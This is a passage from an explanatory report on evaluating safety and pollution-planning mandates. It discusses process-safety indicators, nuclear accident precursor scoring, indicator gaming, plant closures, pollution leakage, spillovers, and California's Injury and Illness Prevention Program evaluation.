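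Companies report Tiers 1 and 2 publicly as a rate, which is the number of events multiplied by 200,000 and divided by the hours worked. Since 200,000 is the number of hours 100 people work in a year, a refinery with 2,000 workers and two Tier 1 events in a year has a rate of 0.1. For Tiers 3 and 4, each company largely chooses its own indicators to suit its plants.

Tiers 1 and 2 have common definitions, but such events are rare at any one site. Gomez (2012), in *Summary of CSB Evaluation of ANSI/API Recommended Practice 754*, reported an estimate that a refinery with 2,000 workers would have one or two Tier 1 events a year, and that about 80% of American refineries had fewer than 1,000 workers. At many sites, the rate would have to at least double before an evaluator could distinguish the increase from chance. Tiers 3 and 4 should supply more data, but counts of safety-system challenges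 may not be comparable between companies.

National totals for Tiers 1 and 2 are more useful, and a law that covers hundreds of plants could have a detectable effect on them. Such an effect would be evidence about significant releases, which are closer to disasters than minor injuries such as sprained ankles are. However, Gomez noted that the definitions left out some releases that occurred while the controls worked as designed, and leak fires that workers controlled with steam.

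The theory behind the tiers is that weaknesses in Tier 4 lead to events in Tier 3, which occasionally become releases. Gomez wanted the next revision of the standard to use data to test how well the indicators predict accidents. Published tests of whether the lower tiers predict the higher ones are still hard to find, so that part of the theory is plausible but not established.

### Measuring how close a reactor came

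The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the strongest system of this kind because it estimates how close each event came to a disaster instead of just counting events. In 1978, an expert committee recommended analysing such events, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The disaster here is core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats. When something goes wrong at a plant, analysts enter the actual failures into a computer model of it, leave the remaining equipment at its usual chance of failing, and calculate the probability that core damage would have followed. Suppose a reactor loses power from the grid and has two independent backup generators, each of which fails one time in 100. The conditional probability of core damage is 1 in 10,000. If one generator was already out for repair, the probability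 rises to 1 in 100, even though the reactor was unharmed in both cases.

When equipment is broken but nothing else goes wrong, analysts calculate how much the fault raises the probability of core damage while it lasts. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the usual threshold for a precursor at one in a million, and the threshold for a significant event at one in 1,000. In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had several faults, including damage to the head of its reactor vessel, with a combined score of 6 in 1,000. When the South Texas plant lost outside power in July 2024, the score was 4 in a million. A simple count of near misses would give the two events equal weight, although the first score was 1,500 times the second.

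The NRC in effect has a surrogate index whose weights come from engineering models rather than past disasters. This avoids the problem of having too few disasters to estimate the weights from, but the index is only as accurate as the models. Most of the NRC's plant models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts must assess those risks separately and less precisely. Similar models would also be expensive to build for chemical plants, which differ from one another far more than reactors do.

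Weighting the events also brings back the problem of small numbers. The NRC identified nine precursors from the 165 event reports that operators filed in 2024, and a tenth from an inspection. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), there were 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. By the formula used earlier for accident costs, the 74 precursors contain no more information about total risk than about five events of equal size, which is far too few to detect even a halving of that risk.

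The NRC found no significant upward trend over the decade and took this as a sign that its oversight remained effective. The 74 precursors were the lowest total for any ten-year period in the programme's history, which is encouraging. But the lack of a significant trend doesn't show what would have happened under weaker oversight, and the test could easily miss a real deterioration. Precursors involving emergency diesel generators reached 16 in the last three years, equalling the record, yet the test showed no significant trend in them.

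### When an indicator becomes a target

The National Academies committee doubts that precursor data can support enforceable limits, but thinks they can help regulators monitor the effects of their interventions and help firms assess their own safety programmes. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls it unacceptable for high-hazard industries to ignore precursors. The two positions are compatible because a manager who investigates a near miss may find a faulty valve, and replacing it is worthwhile whether or not near misses predict explosions across the industry.

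Monitoring can also give stronger evidence that a law failed than that it worked. If a law was supposed to prevent explosions by preventing leaks, and accurate records show no fall in leaks, then the law has probably not prevented many explosions. But if leaks did fall, evaluators would still need to show that the decline prevented explosions.

Enforcement is riskier because a target changes how people treat the indicator. Suppose a plant has 100 overdue inspections. Ten are of pressure vessels, and each adds 1 in 1,000 to the annual chance of a disaster while overdue. The other 90 are of minor fittings, and each adds 1 in a million. The regulator tells the plant to reduce the backlog to 20, and the manager clears the 80 quickest inspections, all of minor fittings. The backlog falls by 80%, but the risk from it falls by less than 1%.

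Before there was a target, plants may have carried out their inspections in no particular order, so clearing 80% of a backlog would have removed about 80% of the risk. Old data would then show that overdue inspections predicted risk very well. The target breaks that relationship, which is a failure of comparability in Athey and colleagues' terms. They give the similar example of an advertisement designed to attract clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Teaching to the test has the same effect on exam scores. Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law.

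A plant can also meet a target by postponing an inspection's official due date, describing a release in a way that puts it in a lower tier, or discouraging people from reporting near misses. Gomez criticised API's standard for giving too little protection to employees who report near misses or insist on repairs.

Many Tier 4 indicators measure activities that planning mandates themselves require, such as training, audits and drills. These indicators should improve as soon as firms comply, whether or not the activities prevent any harm. If firms can choose their own indicators as part of their plans, they may also choose ones that are easy to improve.

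Using several indicators makes gaming harder. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring how long people spend on a website as well as whether they click, and a regulator could similarly track the results of inspections as well as their number. It also helps if the body that collects the data has no power to punish anyone. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which does not regulate offshore drilling, includes reports on failures of offshore drilling and production equipment in its *Precursor Safety Data Publications*. An evaluator could also choose some measures that play no part in enforcement, such as the condition of a random sample of pressure vessels. Independent engineers would also have to inspect the same kinds of vessel at plants the law doesn't cover, before and after it takes effect.

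## What if plants close, activity moves or unregulated firms learn from regulated ones?

Comparing regulated and unregulated plants before and after a law reliably measures the law's effect only if both groups keep the same plants and the law does not affect the unregulated group. When dirty plants close, average releases can fall even though no plant has become cleaner. The comparison exaggerates the law's benefit if production moves to unregulated plants, and understates it if unregulated firms copy what regulated ones have learned.

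In the invented figures below, a law covers 100 plants and lowers releases at each by 20 units. Another 300 plants are outside the law, and their releases would have stayed the same without it.

| What unregulated plants do | Change at each regulated plant | Change at each unregulated plant | Difference-in-differences estimate | Change in total releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | −20 | 0 | −20 | −2,000 |
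| Take over production | −20 | +8 | −28 | +400 |
| Copy better methods | −20 | −8 | −12 | −4,400 |

The law looks most effective when production moves, although total releases rise, and least effective when other plants copy the new methods, although it then prevents more than twice as much pollution as in the first row. In both cases, the unregulated plants no longer show what would have happened without the law.

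### Averages that fall because plants close

An average can change because different plants are in it, which is called a composition effect. Let *S* be the average releases of plants that stay open, *X* the average of those that close and *N* the average of new ones. If a share *p* of the original plants close, and new plants make up a share *q* of the later group, the change in the overall average is

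$$(S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) + p\,(S_{\text{before}} - X_{\text{before}}) + q\,(N_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{after}})$$

The first term is the change within surviving plants. The other two come from closures and openings.

Suppose a state has ten plants. Eight release 50 units a year each and two release 175 each, so the average is 75. If the two dirtiest plants close, the average falls by a third, to 50, even though the other eight release as much as before. In the formula, the first term is zero and the closures contribute 0.2 × (50 − 175) = −25.

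Total releases in the state fall by 47%, from 750 to 400. Harm may fall by less, depending on who now makes the closed plants' products. If a new plant in another state makes them with the same equipment, total releases across the two states don't change.

Closures can also make a law look worse. If two of the cleaner plants had closed instead, total releases would have fallen by 13%, but the average per plant would have risen by 8%.

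Giving each plant its own baseline removes the composition effect. In the example, this correctly shows that no plant became cleaner. But if the law caused the two closures, the estimate leaves out everything the law achieved.

Plants also close for reasons unrelated to regulation. Holladay (2010), in *Are Exporters Mother Nature's Best Friends?*, found that import competition was associated with the closure of the smallest and most pollution-intensive American plants. If import competition is stronger in the regulated states, average releases there could fall faster even if the law had no effect. To separate these explanations, an evaluator needs to know when and why each plant closed and how much each plant produces.

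### What happens to plants that leave the data

Researchers often use a balanced panel, which includes only the plants that report in every year. This stops the average from changing as plants come and go, but it can introduce survivor bias, because the plants that last may respond differently from those that don't.

Suppose half of all plants are modern and would cut their releases by 20% with or without a law. The other half are old and would not cut them at all. Under a planning mandate, the old plants in the regulated states close because they can't afford the paperwork. A balanced panel then shows a 20% fall in the regulated states and a 10% fall elsewhere, where the old plants are still open. A researcher would conclude that planning makes plants cleaner, when the mandate only closed some of them.

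The bias can also go the other way. A plant that cuts its chemical use below the reporting threshold leaves the panel, so the panel may lose some of the plants where the law worked best.

Bui and Kapon studied state pollution prevention programmes using a balanced panel that contains only about a third of the available yearly records. In the full data, the patterns of plants entering and leaving were very different in early-adopting and late-adopting states, and Bui and Kapon acknowledged that this could affect which types of plant survived into the panel. Their estimate that the programmes reduced releases by 11% therefore describes plants that reported for 16 years in a row, and may not apply to other plants.

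When plants stop reporting for unknown reasons, a researcher can calculate lower and upper bounds on the law's effect by assuming, as with unreported chemicals, either that their releases stopped or that they continued. Suppose 100 regulated plants release an average of 100 units each before a law. Afterwards, 80 of them report an average of 70 units, and the other 20 have stopped reporting. Average releases at unregulated plants fell from 100 to 90 units over the same period, so without the law the regulated plants would have released 9,000 units in total.

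If the missing plants now release nothing, the regulated total is 5,600 and the law cut releases by 38%. If they still release 100 each, the total is 7,600 and the law cut releases by 16%. The law helped in either case, as long as the missing plants don't release more than they used to. If a business register showed that 15 of the 20 had closed, the range would narrow to between 32% and 38%.

Those bounds are for total releases. Finding the effect on plants that stay open requires a different calculation. Suppose 80 of 100 regulated plants survive, compared with 90 of 100 similar unregulated ones, and that the law closes some plants but never saves one. About 10 of the 90 unregulated survivors would then have closed under the law, but nobody can tell which. The researcher drops the 10 whose releases rose most and compares the remaining 80 with the regulated survivors, then repeats the comparison,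 dropping instead the 10 whose releases fell most.

If releases rose by 20 at the first 10, fell by 20 at the other 10 and stayed the same at the remaining 70, the average change is −2.5 without the first 10 and +2.5 without the other 10. If releases at the regulated survivors fell by 5, the law reduced them by between 2.5 and 7.5.

### Chlorine plants that closed instead of converting

Manufacturers make nearly all chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water in one of three types of cell. Mercury cells can release mercury, diaphragm cells contain asbestos, and membrane cells, the newest type, do the least environmental damage. Plants with membrane cells had less than 1% of American chlorine capacity in 1975 and 20% in 2001.

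Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on Technology Diffusion*, asked how regulation contributed to this change. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a plant will convert or close in a given year if it hasn't already done so:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{X\beta}$$

Here *h*₀ is the baseline chance, *X* describes the plant and the rules that apply to it, and β measures how much each of these matters.

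Only eight of the 51 plants in the main analysis converted to membrane cells between 1976 and 2001. None of the rules on chlorine plants had a significant effect on the chance of converting. Closures contributed more to the spread of membrane cells than conversions or new plants did, because they removed capacity that used the older methods.

Two rules on industries that use chlorine reduced demand for it and appeared to speed up these closures. A typical plant had a 2.1% chance of closing in any year. This rose by about 15 percentage points for plants affected by the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, many of which contain chlorine. It rose by about 11 points for plants next to paper mills, which faced a 1998 rule on releases of chlorine compounds. At those rates, about half the plants next to paper mills would close within five years, compared with a tenth of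 typical plants.

These estimates are fragile. Neither effect is statistically significant in versions of the model that let the baseline chance of closing change over time, and the estimated baseline chance rose in those versions. The paper rule also applied in only about 15 of the 1,181 plant-years in the data.

The finding that regulation did not encourage conversion is no firmer. Snyder and colleagues estimated that TRI reporting requirements raised a plant's annual chance of converting from 1.3% to 2.4%, but with only eight conversions, the increase was far from statistically significant. It is well established that closures were important in this industry, but much less certain what share of them regulation caused.

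Stavins and Miller add that chlorine may be a special case. It is dangerous to transport, so manufacturers tend to build chlorine plants beside the factories that use it. A rule on those factories can then close a chlorine plant that might otherwise have found other customers.

### Does a closure count as a success?

If the aim is to reduce harm, a closure counts as a success when it removes more harm than it creates elsewhere. The chlorine closures probably did, because customers were using less chlorine. When demand stays the same, another plant will usually make up the lost production, and its added releases reduce the benefit.

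A plant closure is not evidence that planning works, because compliance costs may have driven a weak firm out of business, and a tax might have done the same.

The same law can reduce emissions both by making production cleaner and by reducing output. Najjar and Cherniwchan (2017), in *Environmental Regulations and the Clean-Up of Manufacturing*, studied Canadian air quality standards that made provinces impose tougher rules on certain industries in polluted regions. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell by 33% at the average affected plant, mostly because emissions per unit of output fell by 29%. Fine particle emissions fell by 15%, but emissions per unit of output did not change significantly. Instead, the average plant produced 11% less and some plants closed. Najjar and Cherniwchan suggest that cutting particles requires expensive equipment, which only the more productive plants could justify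 buying.

For particles, much of the benefit depends on where the lost production went. An evaluator who saw only that emissions fell in both cases would miss this and think that the rules had made plants cleaner each time.

For rare disasters, an evaluator also needs to know what happened to the dangerous materials. Suppose two plants each store 50 tonnes of a toxic gas. One closes, and the other expands its store to 100 tonnes to serve both sets of customers. A disaster could now happen at one site instead of two, but the largest possible release has doubled.

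### From air to water

Leakage occurs when a regulated activity or its harm moves somewhere the law doesn't cover, which can be another part of the environment at the same plant. For example, a scrubber that washes toxic dust out of a chimney produces contaminated water. If the plant pours that water into a river, a study that measures only air pollution will overstate how much the law reduced harm.

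Gibson (2016, *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*) found a large shift of this kind under the US Clean Air Act. When a monitor shows that a county has too much particle pollution, the state has to reduce it. Gibson found that regulators concentrated on plants within about a kilometre of such a monitor. These plants cut their air releases of particulate chemicals by 38% and increased their releases to water by 105%. Neither their releases to land nor the waste they sent for recycling or treatment changed significantly.

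In percentage terms, the increase in water releases looks larger than it was, because plants on average released about six times as much to air as to water. A plant that began by releasing 600 pounds to air and 100 to water would end with 372 to air and 205 to water. Its total releases would fall by 18%, about half the percentage fall in its air releases. The harm might have fallen by more or less than that, since a pound of a chemical can do more or less damage in a river than in the air.

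Earlier studies by Greenstone, Gamper-Rabindran and Sigman found no sign that the Clean Air Act pushed pollution into water or land. Gibson argues that this is partly because they treated every plant in a polluted county as regulated, which mixed the few plants that responded with many that didn't. This is plausible, but Gibson chose the one-kilometre cutoff by looking at where air releases had fallen, which could exaggerate the fall in air pollution. The increase in water releases also isn't statistically significant at some other cutoffs.

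Those studies concern rules that target air pollution. Planning mandates usually ask firms to consider all their waste and to prevent it at the source, so there is less reason to expect a shift. Lee and Bi (2019), in *Can adoption of pollution prevention techniques reduce pollution substitution?*, tested this with TRI data on more than 13,000 facilities. Adopting more prevention techniques had no significant effect on the ratio of water releases to air releases.

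Lee and Bi did find shifts towards treatment and recycling. Each additional technique per chemical raised the ratio of treated waste to releases by about 8%, and the ratio of recycled waste to releases by 17%. Changes to equipment and processes accounted for most of these increases, while changes to procedures, such as better record-keeping, had no significant effect. Lee and Bi count these shifts as a form of substitution, since prevention aims to create less waste. But the ratios can also rise because releases fell. If a plant keeps treating 100 pounds of waste but cuts its releases from 100 pounds to 92, its ratio of treated waste to releases rises by about 9%.

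The best check is to trace every pound of a chemical through the plant, as Massachusetts requires, whether it leaves in a product, in the air, in water, as solid waste or by lorry to a treatment works. If the figures don't add up, something has gone unrecorded. An evaluator would also have to trace what happens to the chemical at the treatment works, because these have releases of their own.

### From one place to another

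A firm with several plants can shift production away from the regulated ones. Gibson found that when one plant came under the air rules, air releases at the same firm's plants in unregulated counties rose by 13%. The average affected firm had 1.4 regulated plants, which together cut their releases by 4,772 pounds. It also had 21 plants elsewhere, whose releases rose by a combined 2,740 pounds, offsetting 57% of the reduction.

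That percentage is sensitive to small changes in the estimate. In the version Gibson published in 2019, the rise at unregulated plants is 11%, which would lower the offset to about 49% if the other figures stayed the same. Unregulated plants belonging to other firms showed no sign of an increase. The result for air releases at regulated plants was similar when Gibson kept only plants present throughout the study, so plants entering or leaving the data probably don't explain it.

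Relocation can take decades. *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation* (Curtis, Miao and colleagues, 2026) follows American factories for twenty years after the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970. Regulated plants lost 26% of their employment and 30% of their sales relative to unregulated ones, partly through closures. Using an economic model, Curtis and colleagues attribute about 60% of the employment gap to shrinkage in regulated areas and 40% to growth elsewhere. Simply comparing regulated and unregulated plants would therefore overstate how much the law reduced total industrial activity, much as in the second row of the opening table.

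Yet they found no increase in pollution in unregulated counties. They think increased production there created more pollution, but less pollution blew in from regulated counties, which offset the increase. A study that looks for leakage only in pollution data can therefore miss a large movement of production.

Production can also leave the country. In 2009 the United States made its limit on lead in the air ten times stricter, while Mexico kept its old limit. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) studied the effect on the recycling of used lead-acid batteries, such as car batteries, which is a major source of lead pollution. Lead in the air fell by 44% near the American plants where the new limit was binding, most of which recycled batteries. By the end of 2014, exports of used batteries to Mexico had risen fourfold.

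Compared with areas slightly farther away, the share of babies born with low birthweight within two miles of Mexican recycling plants rose by 2 percentage points, from 9.5%. An evaluation using only American data would have recorded the cleaner air and missed this harm.

Battery recycling is an unusually clear case, and most research has found less movement. Tanaka and colleagues cite a study by Hanna, which found that the Clean Air Act led American firms to invest more abroad, but not disproportionately in poorer countries. They also quote the World Bank's 2020 conclusion that strict environmental rules had not caused large relocations. Shapiro and Walker (2015), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, report that air pollution from American factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while their output grew substantially, so factories leaving the country can't fully explain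 the decline.

A planning mandate should cause less relocation than a strict pollution limit, because writing a plan usually costs less than rebuilding a plant. Relocation becomes more likely if the law also makes firms carry out expensive plans. To detect it, an evaluator needs to know which firm owns each plant, how much each plant produces, and what crosses the border. Measurements are as important in the places activity moved to as in the places it left. Mexico did not systematically measure lead in the air outside its capital, so Tanaka and colleagues had to rely on hospital and birth records.

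### When unregulated plants learn from regulated ones

A planning mandate produces knowledge, and knowledge is hard to keep inside a state. An engineer in Massachusetts who finds a cheaper, less toxic way to clean metal parts may tell colleagues at the firm's plant in Ohio or describe it at a trade conference. A supplier may then sell the new cleaner nationwide. When a law changes behaviour among firms it doesn't cover, this is a spillover. If τ is the law's effect on regulated plants and σ its average effect on the comparison group, then, with parallel trends,

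$$\text{estimate} = \tau - \sigma$$

In the third row of the opening table, τ is −20 and σ is −8, so the estimate is −12. Shared knowledge usually lowers releases in both groups, so it tends to make a law look weaker than it is. Relocation gives σ the opposite sign. If both happen at once, they may cancel out and leave the estimate correct by chance.

Bui and Kapon tried to measure how far knowledge from state programmes spread. For each facility, they calculated what share of plants in the same broad industry in other states had access to a programme offering technical assistance or education. When that share rose by 10 percentage points, the facility's releases fell by about 10%, and by about 18% in states that adopted their own programmes late. The corresponding effect for plants in neighbouring states was only about 1%, so a plant's industry seemed to matter far more than its location.

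This may help explain why the late programmes appeared to have little effect. Plants in those states could already have learned the easiest improvements from plants elsewhere. Bui and Kapon conclude that researchers who ignore spillovers would seriously underestimate what the programmes achieved.

The direction of this effect is more believable than its size. Taken literally, the estimate for late-adopting states implies that a 40-point rise in the share would cut releases there by 55%, but average releases in those states fell by only 28% after adoption. The regression also doesn't control for year-to-year national changes within each industry. If a new solvent spread through the electronics industry just as more states were starting programmes, the estimated effect of shared knowledge would include the solvent's benefits.

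Bennear's study of planning laws in 14 states could have the same problem. Her comparison plants were in the same industries as the regulated plants, and some probably belonged to the same firms. If they copied methods from the regulated plants, her 30% estimate is too low. For laws that require planning but not costly changes, copying is probably a larger source of error than relocation, though no study has measured both for the same planning mandate.

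Choosing a more distant comparison group doesn't help much if knowledge spreads through industries. Using a different industry reduces the spillover but makes parallel trends less plausible. An evaluator can instead group the unregulated plants by how likely they are to have learned from regulated ones, using records of ownership, shared consultants and attendance at training courses. If releases fell most at the plants with the closest links, that would suggest a spillover, although linked plants may differ in other ways.

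Random assignment would give the clearest answer. A government could phase in a mandate by covering 20% of plants in some industries and 80% in others, choosing both the industries and the plants by lottery. Comparing the plants not yet covered in the two sets of industries would show how much the mandate's effects had spread to them.

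## What can be learned when a mandate covers everyone or arrives with other reforms?

When a mandate covers every firm, researchers can't compare regulated firms with unregulated ones, so they usually learn more about the effect of enforcing the mandate than about the effect of the mandate itself. When it takes effect alongside other reforms, such as more inspections or new liability rules, they may learn the combined effect but can't separate the mandate's contribution from the rest.

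California has both problems. Since July 1991 it has required every employer to have a written Injury and Illness Prevention Program. The employer must put someone in charge of the programme, look for hazards, correct them, investigate injuries and train workers. The rule covers more than 700,000 workplaces, and two years after it took effect the state cut benefits for injured workers. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, published the first evaluation of the rule in 2012. A 2011 draft by Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program*, describes the methods in detail.

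### Extending the old trend

With no unregulated group, a researcher can project the trend from before the law and see whether the outcome departs from it. This design is an interrupted time series. If *Y* is the injury rate in year *t*, the law takes effect in year *T*₀, and *D* is 0 before that year and 1 from then on, the regression is

$$Y_t = \alpha + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T_0) D_t + \text{error}$$

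Here β₁ is the yearly trend before the law, β₂ is any immediate jump when the law takes effect, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. We expect a planning mandate to show up mainly in β₃, because firms take years to carry out their plans.

The design assumes that the old trend would have continued without the law, which another reform can easily make false. Suppose recorded injuries start at 9.8 per 100 workers and fall by 0.2 a year. A planning law that prevents no injuries takes effect in year 6. In year 8 the state makes it harder to claim compensation, and recorded injuries drop by an extra 1.0 per 100 workers and stay that far below the old trend. Fitting the regression to years 1 to 10 gives β₂ = 0 and β₃ = −0.3. The law seems to do nothing at first and then to prevent more injuries every year, as a successful planning law would. By year 10 its estimated effect is 1.2 fewer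 injuries per 100 workers.

Something similar probably happened in California. The recorded injury rate hardly changed in 1991 and 1992, then fell sharply, faster than the national rate. In 1998 OSHA cited this fall as evidence for safety programmes without mentioning the benefit cuts of 1993. California also had the largest rise in unemployment of any state between 1990 and 1993, and injuries tend to fall in a recession because firms hire fewer inexperienced workers. Mendeloff and colleagues doubted they could build a model accurate enough to remove these influences.

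If a law targets one kind of harm, researchers can check whether that harm fell more than others did. A rule about ladders should reduce falls but not burns, but a recession would probably reduce both. California's rule covers every kind of injury, so researchers couldn't use this check and instead needed an outcome that the benefit cuts would not affect. Mendeloff and colleagues chose deaths because employers report them whatever the compensation rules are.

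### Borrowing a comparison from elsewhere

Comparing California with other states removes the effects of national changes, such as safer machinery, but it assumes that death rates would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Death rates showed no sign of a benefit from the rule. In construction, the sector with the most deaths, California's rate changed between 1986–90 and 1991–95 by about as much as the rates in other large states. Across all industries, California's death rate rose relative to the national rate in the years just after the rule took effect.

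The figures for all industries come from a national census of deaths at work that began in 1992, after the rule took effect. They can show that California did not improve relative to other states after 1992, but not whether it had already done so in 1991. The figures that cover the years before the rule are limited to construction.

Other states may have similar rules. OSHA (2012) counted 34 states that required or encouraged employers to have safety programmes. Earlier studies differed on which states required them, partly because some states had a law but apparently never enforced it. If half the comparison states have a mandate that works as well as California's, the comparison will show only half its effect.

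Comparing states' injury rates in a single year is even worse. In 1998 a Senate committee chairman asked why Washington, Hawaii and California had some of the country's highest injury rates if their mandatory programmes worked. These states also had some of the lowest death rates, which suggests that their high injury rates reflected better reporting.

Synthetic control is a way to choose the comparison more carefully. The researcher takes a weighted average of other states, with weights *w* that are never negative and add up to 1, so that the average matches the regulated state as closely as possible before the law. The estimated effect in year *t* is then the gap between the two:

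$$\hat\tau_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$$

In this invented example, the figures are deaths per 100,000 workers, and the law takes effect in year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| State A | 8.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| State B | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| One-third A, two-thirds B | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The law appears to have prevented 0.3 deaths per 100,000 workers. A simple difference-in-differences estimate for years 3 and 4 would show a rise of 0.1 with State A as the comparison and a fall of 0.5 with State B, because neither state had the same trend as the regulated state.

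The synthetic control method assumes that a weighted mixture of other states that matched the regulated state before the law would have kept matching it if the law had not passed. This is more believable if they matched for 15 years than for three. When deaths are rare, though, the weights may mostly fit random variation, which won't recur in later years. Matching also can't account for a shock that hits only the regulated state after the law begins. California's recession was unusually deep because defence spending fell at the end of the Cold War, and a mixture of states with smaller defence industries might not have had the same slump.

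When a mandate covers a whole country, the comparison has to come from other countries. Most European Union countries already require employers to follow general safety procedures, so a study of a new American mandate would have to find countries without such requirements, or estimate only how much the American mandate adds to them.

### Firms just above and below a threshold

Some mandates apply only above a certain size. OSHA's process safety rule, for example, covers plants that hold more than a set amount of a dangerous chemical. A plant with slightly more than that amount should be very similar to one with slightly less, except that only the larger one has to comply. Comparing them is called a regression discontinuity design. If *X* is the amount a plant holds and *c* is the threshold, the estimated effect is the jump in expected accidents at *c*:

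$$\tau = \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] - \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

The design assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that firms don't choose which side of it they are on. A plant manager who can avoid a mandate by storing 2% less chlorine may well do so.

Suppose 100 plants hold slightly more than the threshold and 100 hold slightly less. In both groups, half the plants are well run and average 2 accidents a year per 100 plants, while the rest average 6. The law does not make any plant safer, but 30 of the well-run plants above the threshold reduce their stock to below it to avoid the paperwork.

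| | Well-run plants | Badly run plants | Accidents per 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 20 | 50 | 4.9 |
| Just below | 80 | 50 | 3.5 |

The law now appears to increase accidents by 37%. A researcher can detect the error because 130 plants are just below the threshold and only 70 are just above it, a pattern economists call bunching. Grouping plants by how much they held before anyone proposed the law avoids the error. Both groups then average 4 accidents, which correctly shows no effect. If the law did work, this comparison would understate its effect at the plants that stayed above the threshold, because the upper group includes some plants that escaped the law by dropping below it.

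A plant that escapes the mandate by keeping less chlorine on site may reduce risk, since it has less to release. That benefit comes from the threshold rather than from planning, and it may be small if the plant takes smaller deliveries more often.

Even a sound threshold study measures the effect only on plants near the threshold, so it is weak evidence about a refinery that holds a hundred times the threshold quantity, where the worst disasters could happen. California's rule has no threshold for coverage, but since 1993 some employers with fewer than 20 workers have had lighter record-keeping duties. Comparing firms with 19 and 20 workers would at most measure the effect of the extra record-keeping, and Mendeloff and colleagues had difficulty seeing how the duties differed in practice.

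### What California's inspectors found

Enforcement still varies under a universal mandate. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, inspects 8,000 to 10,000 workplaces a year and is supposed to check the prevention programme at nearly all of them. Inspectors find a violation of the rule in about a quarter of inspections. Usually the employer has no written programme, for which the median fine was about $140. Only about 5% of all inspections lead to a citation for a more specific failure, such as not training workers, not correcting hazards or not investigating injuries.

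Mendeloff and colleagues asked whether workplaces with these violations had worse safety records beforehand, and whether their records improved after a citation. They left out construction and farming, where the data were poor, and used three sources on individual workplaces or firms:

| Source | Before the inspection | After the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' injury logs, which OSHA had collected since 1996, mostly from sites with at least 40 workers | More injuries where inspectors cited poor training or investigation | Injuries fell after citations for specific failures |
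| Insurance ratings of about 5,200 single-site firms, based on claims since 1991 | Worse ratings where inspectors cited poor training, investigation or hazard correction | Not used, because the ratings average three years of claims |
| Injury reports to the state's compensation system, from 2001 | No significant difference | No significant change |

Using several sources made sense because each misses different injuries. But the improvement after citations appeared only in the employers' logs, which are vulnerable to under-reporting.

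The main result comes from 475 inspections that no accident had prompted. Inspectors cited a specific failure in about 47 of them, and injuries at those workplaces then fell by about 20% relative to the other inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval from a 36% fall to a 1% rise). The draft gives the reduction as 22% in one place and 26% in another, but the regression coefficient of −0.218 converts to 20%. Safety+Health's *California's IIPP reduces injuries among cited employers* says the final report gave a similar figure, a fall of at least 20% over the two years after the inspection. Citations for merely lacking a written programme had no detectable benefit.

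The compensation reports contradict this result less than they seem to. The regression used the logarithm of one plus the injury rate, and the rates in the draft's appendix average about 0.04 injuries per worker. A 20% fall in injuries would therefore change the outcome by only about 0.01, which is half the standard error of the estimate, so the test would probably have missed it.

### Why this is not the effect of the mandate

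All the workplaces in this comparison were subject to the mandate, whether or not an inspector cited them. The estimate therefore compares employers the state cited for breaking specific parts of the rule with employers it inspected but didn't cite for those parts. It can't show how many injuries employers prevented by complying on their own, or how many they would have prevented in 1991 if the rule had never existed.

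The citations may not isolate the effect of enforcing the planning rule. Inspections that cited a specific failure found an average of five or six violations in total, compared with about three in other inspections. If an employer fixed an unguarded saw at the same time as it began training its workers, the new guard, rather than the training, may have prevented injuries. The regression controlled for whether inspectors imposed a fine, but not for how many other rules the employer had broken.

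The 20% result is also consistent with the statewide death rate not improving. If inspectors cite specific failures at about 450 of 700,000 workplaces a year, and injuries at those workplaces fall by 20%, then statewide injuries fall by roughly 0.01%. Inspected workplaces are larger than average, but even an effect ten times as large would be too small to detect in state figures. For the rule to make a detectable difference, employers who are never inspected would have to follow it.

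There is little sign that many more employers began to follow the rule. First-time inspections found an average of 0.36 violations of it in 1993 and 0.40 in 2006. Employers could buy a ready-made programme and never use it, and Cal/OSHA's leaders said that many inspectors asked only to see the document.

Mendeloff and colleagues estimated that the citations prevented between 36 and 120 injuries a year in the industries they studied. They suggested that employers who comply without a citation probably achieve the same percentage reduction, at what could be thousands more workplaces. The study has no direct evidence for this, the most important part of the mandate's effect. An employer that trains its workers only after an inspector insists may gain more from the training than one that would have provided it anyway, or may do it badly and gain less. In Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program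 can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012), Mendeloff judged the safety effects overall to be "real, but not very large".

A voluntary programme in Pennsylvania produced a similar pattern. In *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) found that injuries fell no faster at participating firms than elsewhere. Among participants, however, injuries fell faster at firms that complied well than at those that complied badly. Liu and colleagues thought the programme probably worked where firms carried it out, although firms that comply well may simply have better managers.

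### Could the fall be regression to the mean?

Inspectors might be more likely to cite a workplace after an unusually bad year, when its injuries would tend to fall even without a citation. To limit this problem, Mendeloff and colleagues analysed accident investigations separately, left out the year of the inspection, and compared cited workplaces with other inspected ones. These steps remove any such fall that both groups share, but not an extra fall of this kind at the cited workplaces.

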